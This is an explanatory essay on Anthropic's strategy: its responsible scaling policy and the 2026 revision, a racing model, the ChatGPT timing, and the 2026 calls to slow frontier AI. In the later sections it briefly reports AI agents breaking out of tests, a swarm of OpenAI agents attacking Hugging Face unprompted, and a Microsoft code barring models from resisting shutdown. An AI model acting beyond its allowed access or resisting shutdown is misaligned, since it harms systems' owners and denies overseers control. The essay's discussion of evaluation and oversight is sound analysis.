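Governments were also pressing for such policies. By the time METR published its explanation, Britain's technology secretary and a California state senator were discussing responsible scaling. Anthropic's original 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* acknowledges emerging government policy alongside the work of Christiano and ARC Evals. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. In late October, five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared but only days before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was writing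 its framework. DeepMind's framework came out just before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised governments they would publish such documents. Most of the remaining frameworks came after that promise.

Governments therefore strongly influenced the timing, and METR strongly influenced the design. Anthropic gave an example of a frontier lab using such a policy, which probably made it harder for its rivals to call the idea impractical. Nobody can say how much later they would have acted without that example.

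California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts these rules as a success, but Karnofsky notes that regulation hasn't come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. Lawmakers have so far mostly let companies decide how demanding their frameworks are.

The policy changed some of what Anthropic does. To meet the policy's third safety level, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to this kind of misuse without something very like the policy. According to Anthropic, some other companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons.

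### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. The policy's third version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

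Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, which would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies have been ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. The US government has also done little about AI safety.

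The stricter safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had concluded that its highest level of protection, meant to stop theft by the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if the company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

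Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were below those thresholds. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but his admission is a strong argument against relying on a developer to judge its own models.

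He also says that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, and that no frontier company will slow down significantly because of such a policy. In 2023 METR had already suggested that a developer might continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy contained a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", and Williams and Freund point out that the second widened it. In April 2025 OpenAI also added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

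In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself against them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It promises to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead in building highly capable AI, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have such systems under control. If a rival finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. If Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless competitor, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

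This weakens the race to the top. One company has to make sacrifices before the others do, and Anthropic now says it won't commit to the largest ones unless it is well ahead or its competitors are also careful. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the original policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write theirs, but says Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, then decided that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. If rivals made commitments because Anthropic did, they may also follow it in dropping them.

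### A rival company or a nonprofit?

The best argument for building a company is that some safety work can only happen inside one. To make its filters work, Anthropic had to build them into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that distribute Claude to apply the same rules. A nonprofit could only recommend these steps. Governments also listen to frontier labs. Amodei spoke at Britain's 2023 summit, and the Anthropic employee who posted *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* hoped that companies and countries would build on each other's policies.

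Anthropic also has to stay in business. Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He argues that expensive rules with small benefits turn people against safety, and he may well be right. But his approach means Anthropic will tend to reject a safeguard that hurts the business too much, even when the company thinks the whole industry needs it.

A nonprofit doesn't have that conflict, and METR's staff said openly that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers show why such organisations are useful. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for income and reputation, so a rival lab would struggle to qualify.

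But a nonprofit depends on donors for money and on companies for access. Anthropic chooses its own outside reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Williams and Freund say that outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. METR also had no power to make anyone adopt its policy. It needed a frontier lab to go first, and Anthropic, run by Christiano's former colleagues, did.

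## Did founding Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic's founding probably brought AI products to market sooner. OpenAI seems to have released ChatGPT early because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. It is harder to tell whether the founding also made the underlying models improve faster, since Anthropic's founders would otherwise have worked somewhere else, perhaps at OpenAI. The evidence is weakest on whether Anthropic's safety work has made up for any speed-up.

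### The racing model

AI developers are racing if the fear that a rival will get there first makes them move faster or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published eight years before Anthropic was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled mathematically how this fear could affect safety.

They imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's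 success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/µ. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

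When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 1/2. With a third team, each team's chance of winning falls to 1/3, so each has less reason to make its own AI safe. Cutting safety by one percentage point still gains a team half a point, but the expected loss from doing so falls from half a point to a third of a point. All three keep cutting until safety reaches 1/3 and the risk of disaster reaches 2/3.

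Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5 instead of 1, teams in a two-team race take full precautions, and the risk in a three-team race is only 1/3. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI on bad terms, so they may have increased the enmity as well as the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. But they add that splitting a team would help only if the halves could forget what they knew about each other. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3, so they knew a good deal about what OpenAI could do.

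The model still fits Anthropic badly. It adds a new team without weakening the existing ones, whereas Anthropic took its first dozen or so people from OpenAI, which became weaker as a result. It also assumes that all teams care equally about disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm's payoff in a disaster is zero, which implies that a disaster hurts them all equally. Real developers may disagree about how likely a disaster is, or about how much they would give up to prevent one. A newcomer that cared more than the others could make the world safer by winning, but it could also fall behind and take fewer precautions to catch up.

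The teams in the model also can't win customers by being safer or persuade a government to impose rules on all of them, so the race to the top that Anthropic hoped for can't happen there. The model doesn't include time, so it can show why a third team might make everyone less careful, but not when powerful AI would arrive.

### The first Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead. It released Claude to the public once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. The company also said in the essay that it generally didn't publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress.

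By the time it appeared, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had reached OpenAI in autumn 2022. According to three people who worked there, OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. The staff added a chat window to GPT-3.5, a model they already had. In Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), Deepa Seetharaman and Echo Wang write that without the rivalry the generative AI boom "might not have arrived so quickly".

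This is decent evidence, though it comes from anonymous staff and concerns one decision. It also suggests that Anthropic's restraint didn't work as intended, since the company held back its model to avoid adding to the race, but a rumour of the model was enough to make its rival move faster.

The time gained was probably a matter of months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so the public would have seen a very good language model by about then anyway. But those months may also have affected other companies. In *Empire of AI*, Hao describes how ChatGPT set off a "code red" at Google, which had turned down an earlier internal proposal to pool its computing power for one giant model. Chinese companies and investors also started paying for very large models only after they had seen ChatGPT succeed, so an early ChatGPT release would have brought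 their spending forward too.

### Staying behind the frontier

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years believed that it had promised not to push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, thought this was an explicit policy. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed the subject with Dario Amodei in October 2022 and came away believing that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. Mikhail Samin, a critic who has interviewed people close to the company, says that some prospective employees had the same impression, as did Nishad Singh, an executive at the crypto exchange FTX and another early investor.

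Some Anthropic employees later replied that this was "never an explicit commitment" and had only described the company's priorities at the time. No public document contains the promise as investors remember it. But Moskovitz and Branwen separately formed much the same impression. Amodei was raising money from people who cared about this, and at best he let them believe something that suited him.

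Anthropic's plans soon changed, or had been more ambitious all along. In April 2023, a month after *Core Views* appeared, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had pitched investors on spending $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic told them that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said advanced the frontier.

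The founders once planned a laboratory of about 50 people, but Anthropic has since become one of the leading AI companies. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it compares. Ten days after releasing that model, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the largest offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day's trading.

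None of this measures how much faster AI improved because of Anthropic. Remmelt Ellen, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, concedes that its releases up to late 2024 were not major advances on the state of the art, and that it had been less reckless than OpenAI. Since then Anthropic has often led, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. But no insider has said that OpenAI or Google brought forward a training run because of Claude, as OpenAI's staff said of the launch of ChatGPT.

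### What the founders would otherwise have done

Anthropic's defenders say that others would have scaled up their models anyway. Ellen disputes this with evidence from before the company existed. Amodei's team pushed GPT-2 and GPT-3 to sizes that many colleagues thought absurd, and four of Anthropic's future founders published the scaling laws that showed everyone else how to do the same. Hao also argues that no other company was willing to spend so much on the idea until ChatGPT came out. So it wasn't inevitable in 2019 that somebody would soon scale up models this much.

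That is a good argument against what the founders did at OpenAI, but a weaker one against their leaving. If they were unusually good at scaling, they would have been unusually useful to OpenAI, the lab they distrusted, had they stayed to work on GPT-4 after building GPT-3. Splitting the group may have slowed OpenAI down.

Funding weakens the defence further. Anthropic raised $8 billion from Amazon, which had no comparable stake in OpenAI at the time, so two companies probably attracted more capital and computing power than one would have. The founders could also have left without starting a frontier lab, as Christiano did within weeks. His Alignment Research Center trains no frontier models. Compared with that choice, founding Anthropic almost certainly added to the race. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the group felt it was "on a clock", because the cost of training a competitive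 model kept rising.

Christiano has offered a reason to think earlier scaling did less harm than it seems. If developers had waited, chips would have kept improving, and whoever eventually scaled up could have done so much more suddenly. In hindsight, he thinks this effect was real and large. Ellen answers that buying more chips also leads manufacturers to make more of them, so early scaling uses up the room for a sudden jump but then creates more. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either well.

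Another defence is that safety research needs frontier models. *Core Views* argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that several of the company's safety methods work only on large models. This argument has held up fairly well, since the models of 2021 weren't capable of the behaviour that now worries researchers most, such as agents breaking out of tests. But it supports having access to very good models, which a company could get while staying a few months behind the leader, and the essay warned only against falling far behind.

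Holden Karnofsky has defended the wider strategy. His 2023 essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* lists a successful, careful AI lab among the main ways to lower the risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025, thinks the world is probably better off with a more safety-minded company at the frontier, although he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits. Both men work for Anthropic, and Karnofsky is Daniela Amodei's husband. They may still be right, but the case depends heavily on judging how much worse things would have been without Anthropic, and self-interest and friendship can easily bias that judgment. Ellen says openly that he isn't offering a balanced analysis.

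### Coxon's resignation

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

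Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of his account, though neither had an obvious reason to make the company look worse just before a share offering. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

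The dynamic they describe resembles a result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the paper's model of the race to AGI, the fear of coming second eliminates the value of waiting, so the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In ordinary investment theory, a firm facing a terrible downside would wait. A company whose staff worry about catastrophe can therefore behave much like one whose staff don't. This is a serious problem for the idea that Anthropic makes the race safer by caring more, because it would also have to act differently, which would weaken its position somewhat.

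### The calls to slow down

Five days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had been improving much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

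Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. It did not promise to slow down alone, and Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training.

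Amodei also explained why he had rejected a slowdown in 2023. He thought researchers would have had little to do with the extra time, because they could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. This argument has some merit, but laboratories could have used the time to improve their security, and governments to write rules. METR was already building tests for dangerous abilities that year.

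Sam Altman agreed within hours that frontier AI development needed pacing, and *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. The suspicion is fair, because a market leader gains if everyone slows down while it is ahead. But Anthropic was also inviting outsiders to look for its failures weeks before it sold shares.

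Microsoft answered more vaguely. On 13 September its chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators. The next day the company published a 37-page draft code under which its models must not resist being shut down or expand their own goals. 虎嗅网's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026) describes this as a position on human control and a commercial strategy more than simple support for slowing. 林's *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (2026) reports a podcast interview in which Nadella, asked whether the frontier should slow, stressed spreading the technology widely and keeping competition alive. He compared agents that hack into systems to a database bug, which the maker should stop and fix.

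On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Microsoft did not sign. In November its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that AI improving AI made him very nervous. Abhijith (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, notes that Microsoft was still racing to the frontier.

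Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps on independent evaluators, to different degrees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details.

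In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed areas. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

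There is less evidence of an actual slowdown. Both companies paused some training over the summer while they investigated their agents' break-ins, and in August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. But Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies can agree on limits. Without one, a joint slowdown may be illegal.

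Amodei's position as the head of a leading rival probably helped win the pledge on evaluators. He could offer to go first, and Altman would have looked careless if he had refused. But others had called for a slower pace before Amodei did. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported voluntary slowing and binding rules six days before Amodei's essay. OpenAI had also already brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some outside scrutiny was likely even without Anthropic, though perhaps later and on narrower terms.

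There is no agreed way to weigh such gains against lost time, but Amodei's essay offers a rough measure. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If founding Anthropic brought those levels even six months closer, then by his reasoning the lost time was very valuable, and the company's filters, policies and evaluators would have to reduce the risk by more than that time would have. But if the founders would otherwise have spent those years building larger models for Altman, founding Anthropic may not have sped up AI at all, and even modest safety gains would count in its favour.
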